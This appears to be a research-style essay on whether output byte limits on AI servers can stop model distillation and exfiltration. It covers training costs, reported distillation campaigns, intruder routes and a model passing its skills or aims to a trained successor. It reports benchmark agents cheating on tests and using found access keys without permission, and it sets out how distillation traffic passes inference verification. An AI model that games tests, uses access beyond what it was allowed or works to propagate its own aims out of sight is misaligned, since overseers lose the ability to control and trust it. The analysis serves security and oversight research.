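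It is also far from practical for theft. The search in step 2 grows exponentially with the number of bits a message carries, so a 30-bit message needs about a billion candidate texts. Sending shorter texts makes the search faster but increases the total amount sent. The receiver must do roughly as much work as a full training run, and ends up with the student, which only approximates the teacher. Qiu and colleagues present their method mainly as a way to measure models, and their experiments calculated the message lengths without sending anything.

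### Facts take more room than skills

The same rule for long addition works for every sum, so a short message can describe it, and a student model can practise it on problems that aren't in the message. But knowing one obscure painter's birthplace doesn't help anyone guess another's, so each fact of this kind has to be stored and sent separately.

Several groups have measured how much arbitrary information a model can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on controlled sets of facts such as "USA, capital, Washington D.C." and found a limit of 2 bits per parameter, even with weights stored at 8 bits. They estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random data, which contains no patterns to learn, and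 measured about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-family models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter with random labels, so the result depends a good deal on the model and the method.

A one-trillion-parameter model could hold up to 250 GB of facts at 2 bits per parameter, or up to 450 GB at 3.6 bits. The post-training text in the earlier example compresses to 1.4 GB, so even if it contained nothing but new facts, it could supply less than 1% of the 250 GB. The s1 set, at 1.7 MB, could supply less than 0.001%.

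A real model may not fill these capacities. Much of what it does store is also public, so a receiver could get it from a base model or look it up. But no shortcut like the one for competition maths exists for facts that the receiver can't find elsewhere.

### What could fit in a small message

A few kilobytes of training data can probably teach the receiver's base model a format, a style or a way of approaching problems it can already solve some of the time. A few megabytes were enough to greatly improve performance on competition maths, and something similar may work for other subjects where the base model knows the material but uses it badly. The evidence is thinnest for programming on large projects and for long tasks with software tools, which the small-set experiments above didn't test.

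A small message can't contain broad factual knowledge, or teach an ability that depends on knowledge or skills the base model lacks. Teaching the base model a language that barely appears in its original training data, for instance, would require a vocabulary, a grammar and enough text to train on.

Any particular piece of knowledge can still fit within an output limit. Three hundred pages of specialist instructions come to less than a megabyte of text, so if the sender knows which facts the receiver wants, the size of the rest of the model doesn't matter. An output limit can stop most of a model's knowledge from getting out, but it offers almost no protection against the leak of a dangerous procedure that fits on a few pages.

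## Could a model send instructions instead of training data?

The instructions for training a model can fit in a few megabytes. Someone who has the developer's training code, suitable data and enough computing power can make a model of similar ability without collecting any of the original model's answers. An output limit hardly slows the transfer of such a small file, but the receiver has to pay for the training again.

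### The shortest description of a model

The Kolmogorov complexity of a file is the length of the shortest program that produces it. No general method can find that length, but the length of any program that produces the file is an upper limit.

The first billion digits of π take a gigabyte as plain text, while a program that calculates them can be smaller than a kilobyte. Sending the program saves nearly all the bandwidth, and the receiver does the calculation.

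A model's weights are also the result of a calculation, whose inputs are the training code, the data, and the random seeds that fix the starting weights and the order of the examples. The code and seeds are small. The data are large, but if they are public, the sender can point to them instead of sending them. At 1,000 tokens a page, 20 trillion tokens come from 20 billion web pages, and a list of their addresses at 50 bytes each would take up 1 TB, as much as the weights. It would take less space to name a public collection and include the program that filters it.

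In practice, the receiver would almost never get the same weights. Small rounding differences between machines add up over a long training run, so two runs with the same seeds drift apart. Pointers also work only for data that the receiver can fetch. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists its training data as public information from the internet, information from business partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. A web address would give the receiver only the first of these.

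### What the receiver has to pay

A common rule estimates the arithmetic needed to train a language model as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and another four to work out how to adjust the weights. The example model, with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100, a processor widely used for AI, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 40% of its top speed. Training therefore takes 83 million processor-hours, or 35 days on 100,000 processors. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives a rental price of $2.50 to $3 an hour for each processor, so the training costs between $210 million and $250 million.

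Real training runs can take much less or much more compute. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the compute needed, but developers often train on more than 20 tokens per parameter, which increases it.

Post-training the same model on 4 billion tokens takes one five-thousandth of the computing power. That is about 17,000 processor-hours, or a week on 100 processors.

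A sender can also save bandwidth in post-training by leaving more of the work to the receiver. Suppose the sender replaces the 800,000 finished examples with 50,000 problems, each taking 4 KB including a program that checks the answer. The receiver's model tries every problem 16 times, which produces 800,000 pieces of text. The file shrinks by a factor of 80, from 16 GB to 200 MB, but the receiver's computation grows by only a third. This is because writing a token takes two operations per parameter and training on it takes six. The real increase would be larger, since processors run less efficiently when they generate text and the model may need to go through the problems many times.

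| What the sender provides | Size | Time at 1 TB a day | Operations the receiver performs | Cost of renting processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | 1 TB | 1 day | None | None |
| Post-training text | 16 GB | 23 minutes | 2.4 × 10²² | $42,000 to $50,000 |
| 50,000 problems with automatic checks | 200 MB | 17 seconds | 3.2 × 10²² | $56,000 to $67,000 |
| Code and instructions for a whole training run | 5 MB | Less than half a second | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | $210 million to $250 million |

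The two middle rows assume that the receiver already has a trillion-parameter base model. The 5 MB in the last row is a guess, but even 100 times as much code would take less than a minute to send.

### Four kinds of instruction

Instructions vary in how much they leave to the receiver. The sizes here are rough estimates.

| Kind of instruction | Size | What the receiver must supply |
|---|---|---|
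| Unpublished training methods | Kilobytes to a few megabytes | Data, computing power and engineers |
| Programs that generate synthetic data | Kilobytes to a few megabytes | Computing power, and often a model to write the text |
| Tasks with automatic graders | Megabytes to gigabytes | A base model that already solves some of the tasks, and computing power for its attempts |
| Live advice | Kilobytes an hour | A training project and a way to ask questions |

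An unpublished method can be worth a great deal per byte. One page explaining how to train the example model with half the computing power would save the receiver more than $100 million, though it would save very little for a receiver who couldn't afford the remaining half of the computing power.

Programs that generate synthetic data suit skills that follow rules, such as addition, but they can't supply facts that neither the program nor the receiver's own model contains.

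Training a model on graded tasks doesn't require any answers from the original model. Anthropic reports that people who distil Claude without permission want either good answers to train on or tens of thousands of distinct tasks for reinforcement learning.

Live advice can address the receiver's actual problem, such as a training run that has stopped improving. A 4 KB page of advice every hour for six months comes to 17 MB. Researchers who hand most of their work to a model use far more text, but still little compared with the cap. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of model input and output a day, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). At $15 per million output tokens, the price of Gemini 4 Neon, $600 buys at most 160 MB of text. A hundred such researchers would receive up to 16 GB a day, or 1.6% of a 1 TB cap.

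None of this requires a thief to hide data in answers, so inference verification wouldn't flag it. An intruder might not need the answers, because Redwood Research's design leaves some room on the outgoing cable for other traffic, such as remote administration, and a few megabytes of instructions could fit there.

### Can models train other models?

A model that sends useful instructions has to know how to train a model, or at least have access to a method that works. PostTrainBench tests part of this skill. Rank and colleagues give an AI agent a base model with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, one test to improve it on, internet access, and ten hours on a single H100 GPU. The agent has to find its own data and write its own training code. It may not train on the test questions or submit a different model. The final score is a weighted average over four base models and seven tests, in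 subjects ranging from maths to health advice.

In March 2026, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, raised the models' average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The official post-trained versions of the same models scored 51.1%. Much of the agent's gain may have come from teaching the models the expected answer format, because the base models scored 18.1% without training when given a few worked examples in the prompt. A later version of *PostTrainBench*, for the ICML conference, reports 27.9% for the best agent.

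Scores have since risen quickly. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports 36.2% for an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.0% for its own system, which uses the Chinese model GLM-5.2. The 39.0% score covers 72% of the gap between the base models and the official versions, up from 36% in March.

Agents do best on narrow skills. Models trained by Sol's agent scored 94% on a test of calling software functions, while the official versions scored 85%. On competition maths, the agent's models scored only 7.5%, compared with 29% for the official versions. The agent has the advantage of training a separate model for each test, whereas an official version has to be good at many things at once. But official versions get more computing time, since Rank and colleagues note that official post-training takes thousands of processor-hours.

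Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training one, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. When a judging model detected a forbidden shortcut, the run received the base model's score, but any cheating it missed would inflate the results.

Agents may also improve if developers train them specifically for this work. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that produces large numbers of post-training tasks for agents to practise on.

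For bigger models, most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, after a researcher gave it a loosely worded request. Sol found the settings, chose the processors, started the training and checked that it was running. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, an OpenAI employee then clarified that Sol had adapted most of the settings from its own post-training. He estimated that this saved two researchers about two weeks of extra work.

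The clarification makes the achievement smaller, but the example is more relevant here because someone who received a developer's instructions would also have to adapt a working method to a different model. Sol could apparently do much of that, but it did so inside OpenAI, with the company's own software and processors.

According to OpenAI's wider figures, its models do a lot of research work under close supervision. In September 2026, the company reported that its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and they still chose the research priorities.

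Anthropic tests internally how much each new model can speed up training code. The website The State of AI reports that the speed-up rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. This task has a clear score, and the gain doesn't carry over to research as a whole. People now have trouble reviewing all the code Claude writes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It considered the report's staff survey weak evidence, partly because of its small sample.

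An independent study from July and August 2026 reported less favorable results. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished research papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and money for processors. The papers' original authors then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

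The agents managed all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents gave up promising ideas after small, weak tests and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When other AI models pointed out serious flaws in review, the agents mostly added caveats. A repeat of one experiment with Sol had similar problems. The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them.

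These failures matter most if the sender has to invent a method. Passing on a method that a developer has already tested requires much less judgement, and the agents did well at the kind of engineering the receiver would then need.

### What a model knows about its own training

A model doesn't automatically have information about how its developer trained it. The weights result from the training settings but contain no readable list of them. The model can get such details from text in its training data or prompt, but developers publish few of them. For example, OpenAI's description of GPT-5.6's data names broad types of sources but doesn't list the sources. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card doesn't mention Sol's work on Luna.

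If a customer asks for the details anyway, the model may repeat what is publicly known about older models or make up a plausible answer. A wrong answer could waste a very expensive training run, so the customer would have to test the advice on small models first. Some methods that work on small models fail on large ones, so advice that passes these tests could still fail in the full training run.

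A model that works as a research agent inside the company, by contrast, can read the training code, the settings and the results of failed experiments while it works, as Sol did when it looked for settings to use on Luna. What it could send out depends mainly on which files it can open. A human intruder with access to the same files could copy them without the model's help, and Greenblatt has remarked that internal code can also be stolen.

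### How much is already public

If published research already explains how to train a strong model, leaked instructions add little. *TrainExplorer* offers some support for this view. Its system chooses methods from a library of more than 300 published papers and changes one part of the training at a time. It scored 39.0% using GLM-5.2, while an ordinary coding agent using the same model scored 31.7%. In a separate test on one small base model, removing the step that chooses methods from the library lowered the score from 37.8% to 32.5%. Well-organised public papers therefore helped considerably, and the system also beat an agent that used a leading closed model.

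Open-weight models also come fairly close to closed ones. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses an index that combines many tests. On that index, the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking from November 2025 scored 145.1 and Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro from June 2025 scored 146.2, a difference well within the margin of error. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that six of the top ten models on the Arena leaderboard, where users vote for the better answer, had closed weights and four had open weights. It also warned that developers may partly tune their models to that leaderboard.

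This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a developer can publish its model's weights and keep its methods secret. Some developers may also have trained on the outputs of closed models. Anthropic accuses Moonshot, which makes Kimi, of distilling Claude, so we can't tell from Kimi's score how well it would have done with published methods alone.

Unpublished methods could save whoever receives them the experiments needed to find them. A paper usually describes what worked, while a developer's internal records also show what failed, which data mixtures were best and which problems appeared only at large scale. Developers keep these details secret presumably because they think them valuable, although they may also have legal reasons for not describing their data. No public study has measured how much computing power such records would save.

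Both views can be right for different receivers. Published methods and an open-weight model are probably enough for someone who wants a capable model for a narrow purpose. Leaked methods would help most if the receiver already had large data centres and was trying to catch up with the leading developers, because even a small efficiency gain would be worth a lot of money.

### Successors and copies

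Instructions normally produce a successor, a newly trained model of similar or greater ability. A successor doesn't share the original's particular facts, mistakes and habits unless its training data happen to include them. It might still match the original on stated tasks, as a functional copy must, so test scores alone can't show where a model came from. For example, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student beat o1-mini on several tests, although DeepSeek had trained it on answers from R1.

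The difference between the original model and a successor hardly matters to someone who wants a model that can write software or find security flaws. A successor may even be better, because the receiver can use a newer base model and more data. The difference matters to someone who needs the original's private training data or wants to study its weaknesses, since an attack that works on one model may fail on another.

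The difference between instructions and training data would also matter if a model tried to preserve its own goals. The model could describe those goals in a page of text, but the receiver could ignore the page, and training on a description might not produce the same goals.

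## Who could use this route, and what has been observed?

A paying customer, an intruder who has taken over the model servers, or the model itself could send out the text used to train a student model. Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accuse several Chinese companies of collecting such text on a very large scale as customers. There seems to be no public report of an intruder or a model doing this.

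The table lists what each would need to add skills to an existing base model. The volumes range from 19 MB (the s1 training set) to 16 GB (the earlier post-training example).

| Who sends the text | Access | Volume | Computing power | Outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer | An account, or copies of other people's conversations | 19 MB to 16 GB | 7 to 17,000 processor-hours of training | Resellers, if the developer won't sell to this customer |
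| An intruder | Control of the model servers | The same, or about 32 GB for the weights of a small student trained inside | The same, plus some of the developer's processors to write the text | None, if the intruder can train the student |
| The model | Its ordinary answers, or network access when it works as an agent | The same | The same, normally supplied by the receiver | Someone who trains the student, knowingly or not |

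The lower figure for computing power is what s1's 32-billion-parameter student needed, and the higher one is for a model with a trillion parameters.

### Customers and resellers

A customer needs only an account and a way to train the student model. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so the developers it accuses of distillation went through resellers, which open accounts under false identities and resell access. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic closed.

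Some developers didn't have to write the prompts themselves. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report published in September, describes three variations:

- SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.
- MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company, probably to collect the conversations that passed through it.
- Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own, and kept at least some of these exchanges for training.

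In all three, the prompts come from real users with real questions. A developer that looks for artificial-looking prompts could easily miss them.

### The campaigns in bytes

In its first disclosure, in February 2026, Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June, it reported 28.8 million exchanges. If each answer averaged 2,000 tokens, the answers would amount to about 128 GB of plain text for the February figure and 230 GB for the June figure.

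The September report gives the following counts, which are all minimums. The sizes again assume 2,000 output tokens per exchange.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Plain text | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.2 TB | 13 GB |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 184 GB | 2 GB |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 97 GB | 7 GB |
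| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 27 GB | 1.6 GB |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 3.2 GB | 0.2 GB |

The Alibaba count overlaps with the June disclosure, so adding the two would count some exchanges twice.

At about 300 billion tokens, Alibaba's campaign would have produced slightly more than 1 TB of text, the size of the example model's weight file. So a real distillation campaign can be large. It gets past the limit because the developer has already allowed for answers of this kind.

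The campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 24 GB. That is 2.4% of the 1 TB daily cap, and the share stays the same if the developer compresses the answers and lowers the cap to 90 GB. Even if the answers averaged 10,000 tokens, the peak would be 12% of the cap. These percentages use an assumed cap because Anthropic doesn't publish its limit or how much text Claude sends out.

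Alibaba spread this traffic over more than 3,500 accounts, so an average account received fewer than 860 answers a day, or about 7 MB. A programmer running several coding agents might use as much. A limit on each account's output would therefore have to be quite strict to affect the campaign, and Alibaba could respond by using more accounts.

The price of the text is not much of an obstacle either. At Gemini 4 Neon's price of $15 per million output tokens, 300 billion tokens cost $4.5 million, while the computing to train the example model from scratch costs more than $200 million. The $4.5 million excludes the cost of the prompts, and Claude's prices differ. Anthropic says that resellers often pay with stolen cards or use stolen access keys.

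An exchange isn't the same as a training example, though. An agent working on one programming task may make hundreds of requests, and Moonshot and DeepSeek used some of Claude's answers to serve customers. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. The exchanges outnumber the 800,000 examples used to train DeepSeek's distilled models by nearly 190 to 1, but that doesn't mean they provided 190 times as much training data.

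Some of the traffic was engineering help, which is the closest thing so far to a real case of sending instructions instead of training data. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude to build internal infrastructure and reinforcement-learning tasks and to study model designs. SenseTime used it to write the distillation software and then to start and monitor training runs. Zhipu used it to write tasks with solutions and tests. Anthropic doesn't give a separate count of these exchanges.

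### How strong the attribution is

Anthropic attributed the February campaigns by matching network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure details. In some cases, other companies had seen the same behaviour on their own services. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and the metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. During its campaign, MiniMax moved almost half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

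These methods are sensible, but Anthropic hasn't published the underlying logs, so outsiders have only its description of the results. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it used the February disclosure to argue for export controls on advanced chips. The accusations could still be true, but both facts are reasons to want an independent check.

Other American companies have made similar accusations. Lawfare reports that Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, which would be less than 1 GB at 2,000 tokens per query. In July 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's systems to make its Kimi K3 model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. But on 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as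 Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

The US government's fullest account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory that the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI released on 8 September. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They say the Chinese government has probably been aware of this.

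The agencies' scale fits the worked examples fairly well, since the post-training set was 4 billion tokens. But the advisory contains several details that are hard to reconcile:

- The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a list of American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025". The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September.
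- They say DeepSeek used those models to train R1 and V3, but they also date R1 to early 2025, before most of the listed models existed. DeepSeek later released updated versions of both, so the agencies may mean those, but they don't specify this.
- Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI published that model's weights for anyone to use, so its answers reveal nothing that OpenAI was protecting.
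- They say Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos class of models. The only attempt on Fable it describes is Zhipu's, which Zhipu abandoned because of the model's cyber safeguards.

These could be editing errors, or the agencies may have evidence that they can't publish. Either way, the lists of models are too unreliable to show which teacher contributed to which student.

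The claim about Fable and K3 had already caused a dispute in July, when White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, since Fable became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July.

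Xian's dates make it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 from scratch on Fable's answers, but they don't rule out a last round of post-training. Four billion tokens come to 2 million exchanges, which would take eight days to collect at the average rate Anthropic later reported for Moonshot, about 250,000 exchanges a day. Post-training a trillion-parameter model on them would take another week on 100 processors, or less than a day on 1,000. This timetable is possible but would leave very little time for testing. Moonshot could also have used earlier Claude models over a longer period.

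Shen also reports that several AI experts called the accusations "political" or "reckless" and pointed out that copyright doesn't cover a model's output. This is an objection to the word "theft" and doesn't bear on whether Moonshot trained on the output.

China's government rejected the September advisory. According to the Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*, the commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards and of using the issue as a pretext for an industrial monopoly. The foreign ministry credited China's progress to its own science and technology. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), the state-run Global Times reports that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique used worldwide, including by American companies, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against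 Chinese firms.

The companies have said little in response to the advisory. Moonshot declined to comment to AFP. National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model ‘distillation’* reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai didn't immediately respond to requests for comment. China's official replies mostly defend distillation in general and don't address the specific accounts, dates and totals.

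The best evidence that doesn't come from the accusers is a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, published by The Straits Times in November 2026 as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In one openly published project from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In another, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. The documents confirm that training Chinese models on American output is common, but not how large the covert campaigns were or who ran them.

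### How much the students gained

The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. A US official told Reuters it was the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, telling Reuters it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Measuring the gain would require training the same base model with and without the collected answers, then comparing the two on the same tests. None of the accusers has published such a comparison for Qwen, Kimi or GLM. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains in coding, reasoning and agentic work from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no scores. The small experiments described earlier make large gains on particular tests believable, but they can't show how much of a finished commercial model's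 performance comes from one teacher model, because the developer also uses its own data, methods and reinforcement learning.

Anthropic also claims that distillation can help a student reach dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even if the collected answers contain little about those subjects. Lee and colleagues, however, found that abilities absent from a teacher's outputs mostly don't transfer. Both could still be true if the student's base model already knows the subject and learns from the teacher how to reason about it. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this explanation without the company's results.

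Independent writers are more sceptical about the effect of distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by an AI researcher, accepts that a frontier model's answers are an efficient way to start teaching a student model to reason, especially if they are used early in training. But it considers the effect oversold and doubts that Chinese labs would slow down much without distillation. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects that losing distillation would temporarily set back some labs, mainly the independent ones, because large technology companies have plenty of their own data.

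Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argues in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers, so developers no longer need to collect answers from Claude or GPT. Using open-weight teachers makes attribution harder, because a student may learn from an open-weight model that was itself trained on a closed model's answers.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Even accurate counts of exchanges measure only how much the companies use American models. The sceptics are asking how much the companies would lose without them, which nobody has tested. A company may use the models heavily because they are cheap and convenient, and still lose little if it has to switch to another teacher model or pay for human-written data.

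Broader comparisons between the United States and China don't settle the question. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Just Security cites an estimate that the United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14%. It also cites the Brookings Institution's view that distillation may partly explain how Chinese labs stay so close to the frontier with much less computing power.

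Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* makes that explanation somewhat more plausible. It argues that labs with little computing power are unlikely to find new methods much faster than labs with more, so they probably need some way to follow the leaders. But they could also do that by reading papers or studying products, and a seven-month lag is compatible with any of these.

A White House memo from April 2026 said that models distilled without permission appear to match the original on selected benchmarks but "do not replicate the full performance". Noah Lebovic replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (2026) that this was no longer consistently true, citing the hacking abilities of Zhipu's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample.

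If a student model really outperforms its teacher on some task, the teacher's developer can't count on copies always being inferior. The result would also suggest that the student's developer added something that wasn't in the teacher's answers.

Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, is a similar case. In September, Anthropic warned that it rivalled Claude Mythos in hacking, yet Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the public. It says Zhipu collected solutions to hacking exercises from another American lab's best model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. If Anthropic is right, GLM-5.3 came to rival Mythos in hacking without copying it. Nobody has published enough to show how much of that ability came from Zhipu's own work and how much from the other lab's answers.

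### An intruder who trains a student inside

Gaining control of the model servers is harder, but it gives an intruder more freedom. The intruder could train a smaller student on the developer's own processors and send out only the student's weights. Redwood Research's post describes this as hard to hide and not clearly worthwhile. Greenblatt thought an intruder who could reach the developer's training code might as well take it and train a model elsewhere. Training inside would add only the use of the developer's processors and any efficiency gained by learning from a teacher.

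The training would be hard to hide if the student started from random weights. A student with 32 billion parameters would need 640 billion training tokens, following the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Training it would take about 85,000 processor-hours, and having a trillion-parameter teacher write or score that much text would take roughly another 890,000. The whole job would occupy 1,000 of the developer's processors for about 40 days.

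Distillation would be easier to hide if the intruder brought in an open-weight base model and only post-trained it. With 4 billion tokens, the student needs about 530 processor-hours and the teacher about 5,600. A hundred processors could finish in about two and a half days, and a large company that doesn't track its processors closely might not notice.

But an intruder would gain little by training the student inside. At 8 bits per parameter, the finished student takes up 32 GB, twice as much as the plain text it trained on. The intruder would do better to send out the text and train outside, where the same examples can also be used on a larger base model. Training inside could still make sense if the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities, which are far too large to send out, or if the intruder trains only an adapter for a public base model, since an adapter can be much smaller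 than 32 GB.

### An intruder who only generates text

Greenblatt also raised the simpler possibility that an attacker uses the hacked servers to run the model without monitoring. He thought this would be considerably less bad than losing the weights, though it could still cause huge problems. He guessed that a developer could make it hard for the attacker to keep doing this undetected.

Such an intruder might, among other things, generate text for training a student model. The post-training example uses 4 billion tokens, which is 1.6% of what the example service generates in a day. Spread over a month, that is about 0.05% of the traffic, so processor use and outgoing traffic would change little, and the answers would pass inference verification.

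Unlike a customer, an intruder pays no bills and has no account to lose. The intruder may also be able to record reasoning that customers never see and switch off filters that would block certain answers.

Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to generate any new answers. In Greenblatt's design, someone who broke into the outer data centre could copy customers' answers there without using the capped cable, because the answers have already crossed it. The inner data centre would still protect the weights and any reasoning that stays inside.

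Customers can buy most of this text, so breaking in makes the most sense for a model that the developer doesn't sell, such as Claude Mythos, or one whose reasoning it hides. The publicly reported campaigns involved stolen access keys, but those give access to a customer's account, not control of the model servers.

### The model as sender

A model could also try to pass on its abilities or aims without its developer's approval. This would take more than writing good training examples:

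1. The model has to get suitable text out, either in answers to customers or through network access when it works as an agent.
2. Somebody has to collect the text and recognise it as training data, or receive it already arranged that way.
3. The receiver needs a base model and the computing power to train it.
4. The receiver has to be willing, or has to believe that the text is for something else.
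5. If the model wants its aims to survive, the training has to transfer those as well as its skills.

For a narrow skill, producing enough text is the easiest part. A training set the size of s1's has 4.7 million tokens, which an agent could produce during a long project. The text would cost about $70 at Neon's price, and renting processors to train s1's student about $20. Covering more skills would require more text, and somebody would have to check that the examples taught what they were meant to teach.

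Finding a receiver is harder. A sympathetic person might train the student deliberately, or someone might download the examples believing they were an ordinary public dataset. If Anthropic's account of the 2026 campaigns is right, several companies with plenty of computing power already train on Claude's answers, so a model wouldn't have to recruit anyone. But those companies choose the prompts, discard answers they don't like and mix the rest with other data, which would limit the model's control over what their students learned.

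A functional copy would also be unlikely to keep the original's aims by default, because two models can solve the same programming problems with quite different aims. Hidden transfer of dispositions probably wouldn't help much, since the receiver would usually start from a different base model. The sender could write examples that openly display its aims, but a receiver who read the examples could remove them or train against those aims.

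Hidden transfer would be a greater concern if the receiver were the developer. Developers use their models to write training data for new ones, often in the same family, and the effect is strongest between models of the same family. The developer also has the computing power to train the new model and no reason to suspect its own data. An output limit wouldn't prevent this, because nothing would leave the servers. However, the new model would be a successor under the developer's control rather than a copy outside it.

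There seems to be no documented case of a model starting any of this on its own. In the reported campaigns, Claude only answered prompts that people sent, and GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained Luna because an OpenAI researcher asked it to. But the absence of reports is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a few megabytes of unusually useful examples in a model's answers would be hard to tell from good work.

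We can't learn much from existing tests either. RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025, measures whether AI agents can replicate themselves. Its tasks cover getting money and computing power, copying weights out of a system, installing a model on new machines and keeping it running there. The best models of early 2025 did well on many of the individual tasks but struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

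RepliBench treats replication as moving the weight file, so it wouldn't cover a model that replaced itself with a student trained elsewhere. PostTrainBench covers the training part of the route, but the agent doesn't have to copy itself or get anything past an output limit. A test of the whole route would have to give an agent a small output allowance and a base model on the other side of the limit, then measure how closely the student matched the agent in skills and aims.

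## What could stop distillation where a byte limit does not?

Inference verification catches a server that sends text its model wouldn't have written. Someone distilling the model wants exactly the text it would have written, so every answer in a distillation set passes the check. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that defending against distillation "requires an entirely different set of defenses". They also suggest blocking any outgoing message that doesn't answer a request from outside. That rule would stop an intruder from sending out text unprompted, but it would allow every answer to a paying customer's requests.

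The remaining options limit how much a copier can learn from each answer or how many answers one party can collect. All of them also make the service worse for honest users, because a copier's question can be identical to an honest user's.

### Hiding the reasoning

Hiding the reasoning trace removes the text that best shows a student model how to solve a problem. It also keeps honest users from checking how the model reached its answer. In the experiments described earlier, students learned less from summaries than from full traces, but the summaries still helped.

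Those experiments measured the student immediately after distillation. A company building a commercial model would probably then train the student further with reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) tested how well defences work after this step.

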